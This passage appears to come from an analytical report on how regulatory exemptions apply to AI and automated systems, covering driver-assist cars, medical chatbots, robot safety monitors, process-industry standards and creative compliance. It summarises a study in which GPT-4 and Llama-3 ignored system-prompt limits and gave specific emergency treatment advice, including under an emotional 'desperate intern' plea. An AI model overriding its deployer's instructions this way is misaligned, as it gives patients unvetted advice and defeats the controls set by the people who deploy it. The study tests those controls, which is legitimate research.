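In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of car before sale. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which roughly means Level 2. It requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention and to warn a driver who isn't. In March 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was reviewing Tesla's system under the European approval process, and CBT News reported that its decision could influence approval across Europe. A maker that claims Level 2 in countries applying the UN rules moves to a different set of requirements but still faces an outside check,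 whereas the same claim in California takes the car out of the state's permit system.

### The driver as a safety measure

Tesla defends the Level 2 label by arguing that supervision works and that it tells drivers to supervise. Its lawyer told the California hearing that the company had said so "clearly and consistently", according to EVMagz. The argument is good in principle, because a driver who brakes when the software misses a red light prevents an accident as well as a laser scanner that stops a robot when the camera misses a worker.

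How much safety the driver adds depends on how many of the software's mistakes the driver catches. In an invented example, a system would crash once every 10,000 miles on its own. If the driver catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the car crashes once every million miles. The maker then improves the software until it makes one such mistake every 100,000 miles, but the driver, who hasn't had to intervene for months, now catches only half of them. The car crashes once every 200,000 miles, five times as often as before, although the software is ten times better. This is why evidence about the software alone can't justify the exemption.

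Research on attention gives reasons to worry about that second driver. Psychologists have warned since at least the 1980s that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and *Unsafe At Any Level* applies that research to cars. The paper also quotes a survey of owners, which suggests that some answers might show a "lack of understanding" that the technology only assists the driver. According to NHTSA guidance quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to the average driver. Drivers who can't tell the levels apart can't be relied on to behave differently in them.

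*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* also criticises how the law assigns blame. It argues that people tend to blame the driver of a partly automated car even when the driver could have done little to prevent the crash. That would weaken the maker's incentive to find out whether supervision works, since the driver bears many of the consequences when it doesn't.

None of this proves that supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The UN approach seems better than California's on this point because it requires the car to check the driver's attention. A monitoring camera can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, yet it is still a better basis for lighter rules than a statement in the owner's manual.

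### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

Medical device law also starts from the maker's purpose. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this from the product's design and distribution as well as the company's statements. The EU's Medical Device Regulation relies on the purpose the manufacturer gives in the label, instructions and promotional material.

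Companies that sell general chatbots usually say the chatbots aren't for medical advice, so the FDA doesn't regulate them as devices. Many people ask them for medical advice anyway. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that the public increasingly turns to them for health decisions, and Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports growing use among health professionals.

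According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a tool sold in the EU with a specific medical claim is a medical device if it gives advice on diagnosis or treatment, and chatbots marketed as advising patients are probably on the EU market illegally. If two companies offered the same model and it gave the same patient the same answer, only the company that openly stated the medical purpose would be breaking the law.

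*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes how the EU rules require a provider to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of a device, and how poorly this suits a model that can answer questions about almost anything. A provider that can't do this work has an honest reason to disclaim medical use, and the disclaimer removes the duty to do it. Of the cases in these two fields, this comes closest to the inversion, because the difficulty of showing that the product is safe leads, through the disclaimer, to lighter rules.

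### Testing what chatbots do

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep chatbots from acting like medical devices. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024, that the models were decision support tools without FDA authorisation and should support a professional's judgment without replacing it. The models were also told to give no specific directives, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked each model for preventive care advice and for help in an emergency, and repeated the emergency request with a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do.

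The study tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 in five medical settings and repeated each request five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. Neither model's final answers on preventive care were device-like. In the emergencies, which included cardiac arrest, sepsis and stroke, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment that would make a decision support tool a device.

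The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 examples taken word for word from FDA guidance, and the overall rates in emergencies stayed the same. With the intern's plea, the extra examples reduced GPT-4's rate from 80% to 68% but raised Llama-3's from 36% to 76%. The exact percentages don't mean much, because there were so few answers and the same handful of scenarios was repeated. Both models are also long out of date. The study is better evidence that an instruction may fail to control a model's behavior than of how often today's chatbots behave this way.

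Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does nothing for an opioid overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

The preprint of *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) described such answers as violating the FDA's requirements. The journal version calls them "device-like" and lists as a limitation that medical decision support isn't a specified use of these models. The later wording is more accurate because, under a purpose-based test, giving an answer that a doctor might give doesn't turn a chatbot into a device if its maker intended something else.

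A product aimed at health questions is harder to defend in this way. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, is intended partly to diagnose people from their symptoms and refer them to care, which would make it an unregulated medical device. They want the FDA to step in. Their argument relies on the product's design and foreseeable use, which US law allows the FDA to consider, so a disclaimer alone shouldn't defeat it.

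### An exemption that opaque software loses

US law also contains a rule that works in the opposite direction to the inversion. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

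1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't mainly rely on the software.

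The fourth condition makes opacity a reason for regulation. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, explains the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Another tool ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. A third tool, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device partly because the doctor can't see which variables influenced its recommendations.

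The FDA exempts a tool that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis from clinical guidelines. If the tool uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources, it stays under FDA oversight. A developer who can't explain or support a recommendation therefore loses the exemption. If unverifiable components fell outside safety rules, the same failure would help the developer avoid those rules.

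To grant the exemption, the FDA asks for a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, together with information about the individual patient. It doesn't require a fully transparent model, and it mentions machine learning as one possible method. A developer might meet much of this requirement with good documentation of a network whose inner workings nobody understands. The condition can also be too strict. A harmless reference tool could be classified as a device because its maker left out a study report.

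The 2026 guidance also loosened the policy on software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA expected software to offer more than one, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't explained how a developer should judge what is "clinically appropriate". The agency revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size.

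The FDA also stopped treating urgency and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, as separate factors under the third condition. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that more software can now avoid device status. The practical effect is probably smaller than the article suggests, because both factors remain under the fourth condition. Software for urgent decisions still fails that condition, since a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Opaque software must also meet the fourth condition, so the new leniency for single recommendations doesn't help it.

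### Reviewers in name only

The exemption depends on a human reviewer, and a company can supply one cheaply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports an argument by Crootof and colleagues that a company can sometimes avoid medical device regulation by having a medical professional receive its technology's output. A symptom checker for patients is a device. If the company sends the same output to a nurse who approves it before the patient sees it, the software advises a professional and may qualify for the exemption.

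The FDA's fourth condition rules out the crudest version of this. The nurse would need the basis for each recommendation and the time and training to assess it, and the FDA says some developers may have to run usability tests. But the condition concerns what the software enables the nurse to do, and a nurse with a long queue could have all the information and still approve every recommendation. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to slip some wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the nurse catches.

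The FDA doesn't accept human review as a safeguard when there is no time to think, which raises doubts about Level 2 driving, where a driver may have only a second or two to correct the car. The comparison isn't perfect, because a driver needs less explanation than a doctor. A driver can see a truck without knowing why the software failed to brake, while a doctor often can't judge a risk score without knowing where it came from. But the driver needs to be paying attention at the right moment, and California's rules for supervised cars largely assume this.

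### Disclaimers and motive

In both fields, a disclaimer can change which rules apply without changing the software. It reduces risk only if people act on it, and there is good reason to doubt that all drivers and patients do. The medical exemption is better designed because it applies only if the maker gives the professional the means to supervise the software.

This does not show that the makers wrote their disclaimers to avoid regulation. Tesla's cars do need a driver's attention, and nobody has validated a general chatbot for every medical question. Widen and Koopman show that Tesla's classification lets it avoid California's supervision, but that is not evidence that Tesla chose it for that reason. If anything, the DMV's findings suggest the opposite, because they describe Tesla making its cars sound more autonomous than they were. A company trying mainly to look like a maker of Level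 2 systems would probably not have chosen the name "Full Self-Driving".

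## When an exemption does no harm: safety carried by another component

If nobody can show that component B, the camera that stops the robot, detects people reliably enough, the safety analysis should assume that it doesn't detect them at all. The cell's designer then adds a certified laser scanner and relies on that instead. The camera may still be useful, but no worker's safety depends on it, so the safety rules can ignore it without leaving anyone less protected.

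A component's risk-reduction credit is the factor by which a safety analysis may assume it lowers the risk. A device shown to prevent nine out of ten accidents gets a credit of 10, because it cuts the risk to a tenth. A device without such evidence gets a credit of 1, so the analysis assumes it doesn't reduce the risk.

Under this answer, nobody can verify the camera, but the camera no longer affects whether the robot injures people. The second claim is true only under certain conditions.

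The verified part has to cover every hazard that the unverified part can create. A light curtain across the entrance protects people who walk in, but it doesn't help if component D, the learned motion planner, swings the arm so fast that the gripper throws a workpiece out of the cell. Protecting against that hazard requires a solid fence or a separate limit on the arm's speed.

The verified part also has to be independent. If the planner and the speed limiter run on the same computer, one crash can disable both. If the planner can write to the limiter's settings, a fault in the planner can raise the limit.

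Finally, the verified part has to act in time. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and an arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop after the person breaks a light curtain's beam, the person covers almost a metre before the arm stops. The curtain therefore has to be at least that far from the arm's reach. If the planner later learns to move the arm faster, and stopping takes 0.9 seconds, a curtain placed at that minimum distance is about half a metre too close.

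Existing guidance for machinery uses this reasoning. CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2022), the European adoption of ISO's short report on machine learning, lists packaging robots and precision herbicide sprayers as applications without safety implications. Its example with safety implications is an automated vehicle operating without perimeter safeguards. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat an AI crop sprayer as a possible safety component because it could spray people nearby. Both classifications of sprayers can be correct, depending on what else protects people from the spray.

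### A learned controller with a monitor

A common way to meet these conditions is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody trusts, a simpler controller that is safe, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In the robot cell, it could work like this:

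1. The learned planner proposes the arm's next movement.
2. The monitor calculates whether the arm could still stop before reaching a person or the edge of its permitted space.
3. If it could, the monitor passes the movement to the motors.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor ignores the planner and hands control to the fallback, which brakes the arm and holds it still.
5. The planner gets control back only under conditions that the designer has set in advance, such as an empty cell.

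Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback, and the sensors and brakes that these components use. They don't have to verify the planner, because its plans could all be bad without hurting anyone.

The hard part is the rule for switching, which engineers have to design separately for each system. The monitor must switch while the fallback can still work, so its switching rule has to account for how long braking takes at every speed and load. The fallback also has to be safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride, and that cutting the power may release a load. If the fallback is a person who needs longer to take over than the remaining safety margin allows, the robot also needs a safe way to wait.

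*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes three measures for judging a monitor: how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much performance is lost. In an invented test of 1,000 runs, the planner alone would hit a worker in 20 runs. With the monitor, it hits a worker in 2, and the monitor interrupts 50 runs that would have ended safely. The planner can be exempt only if the remaining hazard is low enough, and 2 collisions in 1,000 runs is far too many, even though the monitor prevents 90% of collisions.

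Fraunhofer IKS tested a version of this architecture with Hitachi. In the simulation, a robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in various ways. The researchers trained the arm's planner by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They listed the ways the planner could go wrong and wrapped it in an "AI Safety Envelope" of self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures. They then ran 10,000 scenarios and measured how many ended safely and how many ended with the task done.

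Each measure increased the share of safe scenarios, and combining them all increased it more than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have been safe without it, but the researchers considered the lost productivity acceptable. Fraunhofer IKS's account does not give the size of these effects.

The study supports the architecture, but it doesn't show that the planner could be exempt. If the combination works better than each single measure, then each measure alone misses some dangerous situations that another catches, and nothing guarantees that the full set catches them all. An envelope that makes an unreliable planner safer is valuable, but exempting the planner requires an envelope that keeps the system safe enough whatever the planner does. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) appear to describe the same project in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI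 Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, and note that little work exists on safety architectures for AI that controls machines.

### How refineries treat ordinary control systems

The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, has handled a similar problem for decades without AI. A basic process control system keeps temperatures, flows and pressures where the operators want them. It is usually too complicated and too often changed to build like a safety device. A separate safety system shuts the plant down when something goes wrong. The control system can still prevent many accidents and cause others.

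IEC 61511, the industry's functional safety standard, limits the risk-reduction credit a company can claim for a control system that doesn't conform to it. Under the first edition, published by IEC (2003), that credit has to be below 10, and a company that claims more than 10 has to design the system to the standard's requirements. The 2016 edition allows a credit of exactly 10, according to a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis, whose president, Ed Marszal, sits on a committee that works on the standard.

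The other limit applies when the control system itself could cause an accident. IEC doesn't allow the analysis to assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In another episode, Kenexis calls this the most argued-over sentence in the standard. Marszal agrees with critics that the figure is pessimistic for most control loops, but defends it, partly because people can change a control loop or switch it to manual without the formal procedures that apply to safety systems. A company that wants to assume a lower rate has to prove it, and may have to treat the loop as a safety-critical controller. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), likewise treats a system as safety-related if anyone needs to claim a rate lower than 1 in 100,000 hours to show that the risk is tolerable.

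Under these rules, a lack of evidence never reduces a plant's overall obligations. A company that can't show its control system is reliable may leave the system outside the standard, but then it gets little or no credit for the system, must count the system's failures as causes of accidents, and must provide the missing protection elsewhere.

Marszal's main example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the safety system cuts off the fuel. Because restarting the furnace is slow and expensive, many companies program the control system to turn the flame down first and delay the full shutdown. Turning the flame down is much like component C slowing the robot near people. The companies want credit for it, and Marszal thinks they should get credit of up to 10 if they document the function, test it regularly and can show that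 the equipment is good enough.

The credit also depends on what caused the problem. If the flow dropped because the control system's own flow sensor failed, a response that relies on that sensor won't work, so it gets no credit. Under the 2016 edition, a company can count on at most two layers of protection that run through the control system, or one if the control system caused the problem. Marszal says that two layers that share nothing but a processor can together reach a credit of 100, but not 1,000. He adds that a standby controller doesn't count as independent, since it takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed.

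IEC also has a scope rule for equipment that carries out both safety and ordinary functions. Any hardware or software that could interfere with a safety function counts as part of the safety system and has to meet that system's strictest requirements. A rule like this would cover a learned planner that shared a computer with the speed limiter, even if the planner's maker never mentioned safety. To keep the planner out of the safety system, the designer has to separate it from the limiter.

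### How often the exempt component causes trouble

Safety engineers call each event that would cause harm unless something intervened a "demand" on the protection. The protection that a machine needs depends on how often demands occur:

required risk reduction = demands per year ÷ tolerable harms per year

Suppose the tolerable rate of serious injury in the robot cell is 1 in 100,000 per year, and a dangerous demand occurs once in ten years. The verified layers must reduce the risk by a factor of 0.1 ÷ 0.00001, or 10,000. The owner then installs a learned planner that swings the arm toward a worker ten times a year. The same layers must now reduce the risk by a factor of 10 ÷ 0.00001, or 1,000,000, even though no one relied on the planner to reduce risk.

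A 10,000-fold reduction in risk is the most a single SIL 3 system can provide. A SIL 4 system can provide up to 100,000-fold, but IEC tells plants to avoid needing one where they reasonably can. The cell's designer could combine three verified layers that each reduce the risk 100-fold, for a total reduction of a million-fold if the layers are completely independent. But if one demand in 10,000 coincides with a power fault that disables all three, the total reduction can't exceed 10,000-fold.

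The target isn't much easier to meet if engineers count the protection's failures per hour, as they usually do when demands are this frequent. One injury in 100,000 years is about 1.1 per billion hours, and HSE doesn't accept claims of fewer than 1 dangerous failure per billion hours, even for the best protective systems.

An exempt planner therefore still needs a limit on how often it causes trouble, and evidence that it stays within that limit. The lowest rate that IEC lets a company assume for an ordinary control system is once in 100,000 hours. Industry experience suggests that ordinary control loops do better than this, but nobody has comparable experience with learned planners, so the figure can't serve as evidence for them.

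Showing this is much easier than showing that the planner is safe enough to work without protection. By the rule of three, 30 years of operation without a demand would support a limit of one demand in ten years. A hundred identical cells could accumulate those 30 years in less than four months, provided that nobody retrains the planner during that time. The verified scanner can also log each time it has to step in, so the planner's mistakes can be recorded without anyone being injured.

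### Aviation starts from the worst failure

Aviation authorities start with the effects of a system's failure, rather than whether the system has a protective purpose or how much credit it deserves. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the systems of large aircraft, classifies failures by how severe their effects are, and failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

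| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

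The FAA accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test completely. Manufacturers can instead use "development assurance", which means planned checks for errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The more severe a possible failure, the more rigorous these checks should be. A planner that could fly an aircraft into the ground would get the most rigorous checks, regardless of what its maker called it or how little anyone could prove about it.

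The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, and a single failure must never be catastrophic. A manufacturer that adds a backup to an unverifiable controller can therefore rely on the backup to meet this rule only after showing that the same cause won't disable both.

Even the passenger entertainment system isn't fully exempt. Its manufacturer has to show that the system can't start a fire or disturb equipment that matters for safety, though not that the films play properly. A simple inspection of the installation is usually enough. Component E, the energy forecaster, could be treated the same way, with a brief check that it can't affect the robot as the only requirement.

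This approach avoids the inversion, but it can keep useful AI out of aircraft. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says its proposed AI rules will initially limit how critical an AI system can be and will bar safety-related systems from learning continuously. EASA (2026) acknowledges that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods couldn't. The agency is gradually widening its guidance, and in June it published a draft covering reinforcement learning, the method used in Fraunhofer IKS's planner.

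EASA also accepts that an aviation company may not need to have an AI tool formally qualified if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If the company relies on the outputs without such verification, it must have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

### When nobody can build the fallback

The light curtain works because it can stop the robot for anything that breaks a beam, and a needless stop delays the robot by only a few seconds. A car can't brake hard for everything in front of it, because spray and plastic bags would cause constant emergency stops, some of which would cause crashes. A monitor for the car's perception would have to tell a child from a plastic bag, which is the task for which the developer turned to machine learning.

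Developers can train a second system to detect when the first is likely to be wrong. But *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the monitors researchers were proposing for such models also all relied on the training data. If the data contains no one in a wheelchair at night, the monitor may handle that case no better than the model does. The model's confidence isn't a dependable warning either, since the model can be completely confident when it is wrong.

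Simpler checks can cover part of the task. A radar system can brake for a large object directly ahead without identifying it, and a rule can limit the car's speed in fog. A safety assessment should count these measures for the hazards they cover. But they don't justify exempting the perception system from safety rules, because it is still the only component that detects many of the people the car could hit.

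Carmakers often fill this gap with a supervising driver. HSE's figures for control rooms suggest that a human fallback deserves little credit. The usual assumption is that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action once in ten demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may improve to one in a hundred. There is no obvious reason to expect drivers to do better.

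### Reliance that grows in use

Operators may informally give a component a great deal of safety credit a year after installation, even if it deserved none when it was installed, because they notice that it works and begin to plan around it.

The fuel depot at Buncefield in England exploded in December 2005 after a tank overflowed. The tank had an automatic gauge with several alarms, and a separate switch meant to act at a higher level if the gauge failed. According to the official *Buncefield report*, supervisors relied on the gauge's alarms to control filling, and sometimes let the fuel rise past the highest one. The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. The switch didn't work either, because nobody on the site knew that a padlock had to hold its test lever in position.

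The tank was supposed to have two layers of protection, but the gauge was unreliable and the switch was disabled, so each fault left the depot more dependent on the other device. The switch was simple and well understood, and staff tested it periodically, but this didn't guarantee that it would work. Any exemption for a learned component depends on someone continuing to check that the verified component still works.

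In the robot cell, the same thing could happen through the demand rate. The scanner has to stop the robot ten times a year before the owner installs component C, but only once a year afterwards, because C slows the arm near people. If an engineer then chooses a replacement scanner that is good enough for one demand a year, the engineer has given C an unrecorded credit of 10. A change in the lighting could make C miss people, and the replacement scanner would then face ten demands a year with a tenth of the protection needed. The engineer should therefore calculate the scanner's requirements as if C were switched off, unless the owner has evidence that C deserves the credit.

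False alarms can weaken the protection too. If a cautious monitor keeps stopping production, staff have a reason to bypass it, especially if the learned planner seems to work well without it.

### When no law requires the protection

Refusing to give a component credit protects people only if somebody has to provide the missing protection. EU law requires the robot cell's manufacturer to reduce the risks, so if it can't rely on the camera, it has to add a scanner or a fence. The maker of a general chatbot that disclaims medical use has no such duty to back up its emergency advice with a verified check, even though patients may act on that advice.

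Optional safety equipment creates a harder problem. Suppose no law requires a wheel loader to detect people, and its owner adds an AI camera that can apply the brakes, with no verified device as a backup. If the law demanded full verification, the maker might withdraw the camera, leaving only the driver to watch for people. But under a complete exemption, nobody independent would check a device that drivers will probably come to trust.

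HSE's advice on control systems that aren't safety-related is a reasonable middle course. Such systems may still contribute to safety, so companies should design, operate and maintain them properly, and consider how their failures could increase the demands on other protection. For the wheel loader, that would include checking what happens when the camera detects a person who isn't there and triggers the brakes, because a loader that stops suddenly with a full, raised bucket could tip over.

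## Creative compliance: following the words of a rule and defeating its aim

Exempting an unverified camera does no harm if a verified scanner protects the workers. But a company can get an exemption by arranging its product or paperwork to fit the words of a rule without reducing the danger. Well-documented examples come from company accounting, and a recent one involving AI comes from a New York City law on hiring software.

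### Evasion, arbitrage, avoision and honest misfit

In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), McBarnet describes creative compliance as following the letter of the law while "totally undermining the policy behind the words". The paper draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators. Many of the interviews come from McBarnet's joint work with Christopher Whelan, which includes the 1991 article "The Elusive Spirit of the Law" and a 1999 book on creative accounting.

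In one example, the UK moved to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, and some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement, but the company now bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as any business could, and sold the hot water back to the institution. Water carried no VAT, so neither the company nor the institution ended up paying the tax.

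An institution that burned the fuel and hid the invoices would be evading tax, which is illegal. With creative compliance, a regulator can't punish a company until it has defeated the company's claim to have complied. Even then, a scheme built on legal argument can fail in court without anyone calling it fraud, a protection McBarnet calls "fraud insurance".

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing between legal regimes that treat the same activity differently. Employers in the North Sea oil industry did this when they moved British staff to overseas agencies to avoid national insurance payments. Arbitrage is often a method of creative compliance, but a company that launches a robot first in the country with the fastest approvals may not be defeating the aim of any rule.

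"Avoision", a word associated with the legal scholar Leo Katz, refers to conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. It overlaps heavily with creative compliance but emphasizes legal uncertainty more. The two are hard to separate in practice, because nobody knows whether a clever scheme is lawful until a court decides.

An honest misfit occurs when a component falls outside a rule without anyone having arranged it. The learned motion planner, component D, can fall outside the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component simply because the robot can't run without it. In creative compliance, someone looks for such a gap or builds a product around it. Penalties may deter that person, but only better wording can fix an honest misfit.

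Meers et al. (2023) use the term "creative non-compliance" for the reverse case, in which people break a rule but claim to have kept to its spirit. They found that some people who broke COVID-19 lockdown rules justified it this way. A factory owner who skips a compulsory check, arguing that the new camera obviously makes the factory safer, would be doing the same.

### Keeping debt out of the accounts

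UK company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its group accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

Suppose, with invented figures, that A has £100 million of capital and £100 million of debt. It wants to borrow another £100 million to buy a competitor. If a subsidiary borrows the money, the group accounts will show debts of twice A's capital, which could alarm lenders or breach the terms of existing loans. A can avoid this in three steps:

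1. B issues ordinary shares and preference shares, half of each. A takes the ordinary shares and A's bank takes the preference shares. A now owns exactly half of B, not more than half.
2. A and the bank each appoint two directors, so A doesn't control the composition of the board.
3. Each of A's directors has two votes and each of the bank's has one. A wins every vote by four to two.

If company A runs company B but owns one share too few for B to be legally its subsidiary, B's £100 million of debt stays out of the group accounts. With one more share, A would have to include all of it. McBarnet reports that household-name companies routinely used "orphan subsidiaries" like this in the 1980s.

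The authorities had helped by insisting on the exact wording. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors who had included a company in their group accounts before fully acquiring it, arguing that they already controlled it in substance. The Department of Trade then announced that companies must follow the specific definitions strictly. Companies with orphan subsidiaries could then argue that the law required them to leave the debts out.

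### From detailed rules to substance

Parliament replaced the definition in 1989. A company now had to include another company in its accounts if it had a "participating interest" in that company and actually exercised control over it. Legislators deliberately left these terms undefined so that advisers would have less wording to exploit. The Accounting Standards Board took the same approach in its standard FRS 5, which required companies to report the substance of their transactions, not just the legal form. FRS 5 took nine years and four drafts because critics attacked it as vague and impractical.

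The orphan subsidiary fails this test because A plainly controls B. Advisers responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two companies each own half of a third company and both claim that neither actually controls it, so the debt stays off both owners' accounts.

McBarnet rightly takes this as a sign that broad wording is vulnerable too, but the new wording still achieved something. With the orphan subsidiary, A kept full control and gave up only a share it didn't need. In a real deadlock, A needs another company's agreement for every decision. If the deadlock exists only on paper, a regulator can look at who makes the decisions.

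Advisers also turned the principles back into rules. They asked for guidance on how FRS 5 would apply to particular transactions, and some then treated the worked examples as a new set of detailed rules. Company law had an overriding requirement that accounts give "a true and fair view". Some companies claimed to meet it by putting the true and fair version in the notes, while leaving figures that followed the rules literally in the main accounts, which banks and analysts use to calculate debt ratios.

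The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began work in 1991, enforced the rules cautiously. It could ask a court to make directors pay personally for correcting their accounts. By 2001 it had used FRS 5 once, against a small company, and had never used the "true and fair" requirement to override creative compliance. McBarnet and Whelan concluded that the panel was limiting itself, partly because it feared losing in court. "A daft judge can kill a standard," one regulator told them. An untested power can still deter companies, because nobody knows how far it extends, but the deterrent weakens if the regulator never uses it.

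Interviews are a good way to learn how schemes work and why regulators hesitate, but they can't show how many companies used the schemes or whether that number fell after the reforms. The panel may also have been inactive because it had less to pursue, although McBarnet points to continued aggressive accounting.

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, made creative compliance famous. In *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, McBarnet (2006) argues that the government's enforcement strategy in the Enron cases didn't directly address creative compliance, even though critics of the company's methods had made it a priority. Fraud cases might miss it because a prosecutor who can prove a lie doesn't need to settle whether the law should have allowed the structures that involved no lie, so the next company can go on using them.

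### How firms might avoid the AI Act

In June 2025 Yew and colleagues applied the idea of avoision to the EU's AI Act. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 or add up to 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Firms therefore have a reason to avoid the cost of compliance by staying outside the Act rather than breaking it openly and risking a fine. The paper sorts the possible strategies by what the firm is trying to avoid and gives past examples from other fields.

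| Target | What a firm might do | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Argue that its product isn't an "AI system" or has no link to the EU market | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make crops similar to genetically modified ones but outside the EU's rules |
| Exemptions | Present commercial work as scientific research or open source | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
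| Categories | Stay within the Act but in a class with lighter duties | Chrysler imported a 2001 model as a passenger car, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck |

Two of the scope strategies put a layer, or "veneer", over a model. With a human veneer, the model only advises a person, and the firm argues that the system isn't autonomous. This argument looks weak because the Act's definition includes systems that produce "recommendations". A human veneer could also make a robot cell more dangerous. If the camera triggers a warning on a screen and an operator has to press the stop button, the robot stops later than if the camera stopped it directly.

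The other kind of veneer is conventional software. The network in component B, the camera that stops the robot, might output a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that someone is in the cell. A few lines of ordinary code then stop the robot if the number is above 0.5. The maker could say that the code performs the safety function and the network merely supplies data. But the code can't react to a person the network has missed. Those few lines might exempt the network from the rules for machine learning unless a court judges the arrangement by what it does.

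Defining the intended use narrowly is the category strategy most relevant to component C, the same camera sold for productivity. A customer who changes a system's purpose can take over the provider's duties, so Yew and colleagues expect some providers to be "unimaginative" about what customers will do with their products.

The paper predicts behaviour rather than measuring it. It covers only strategies that follow the letter of the Act, defy its intent and save the firm money. Because the Act was so new, the paper found little documented avoidance and relied heavily on precedents, some of which don't meet these criteria. For example, Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced emissions during tests, were illegal and therefore evasion. The taxonomy also leaves out lobbying, such as VDMA's proposal to narrow the definition of a safety component, which could make veneers unnecessary for a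 whole industry.

Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers state clearly that systems with human or software veneers remain in scope. They want technical standards to specify what a developer must release to qualify as open source, and they suggest that independent bodies, not firms, assess risks. Independent assessment would make it harder to choose a convenient category, but it wouldn't help if a product's maker had already decided that the Act doesn't apply, because nobody would send that product to an assessor.

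### New York's hiring law

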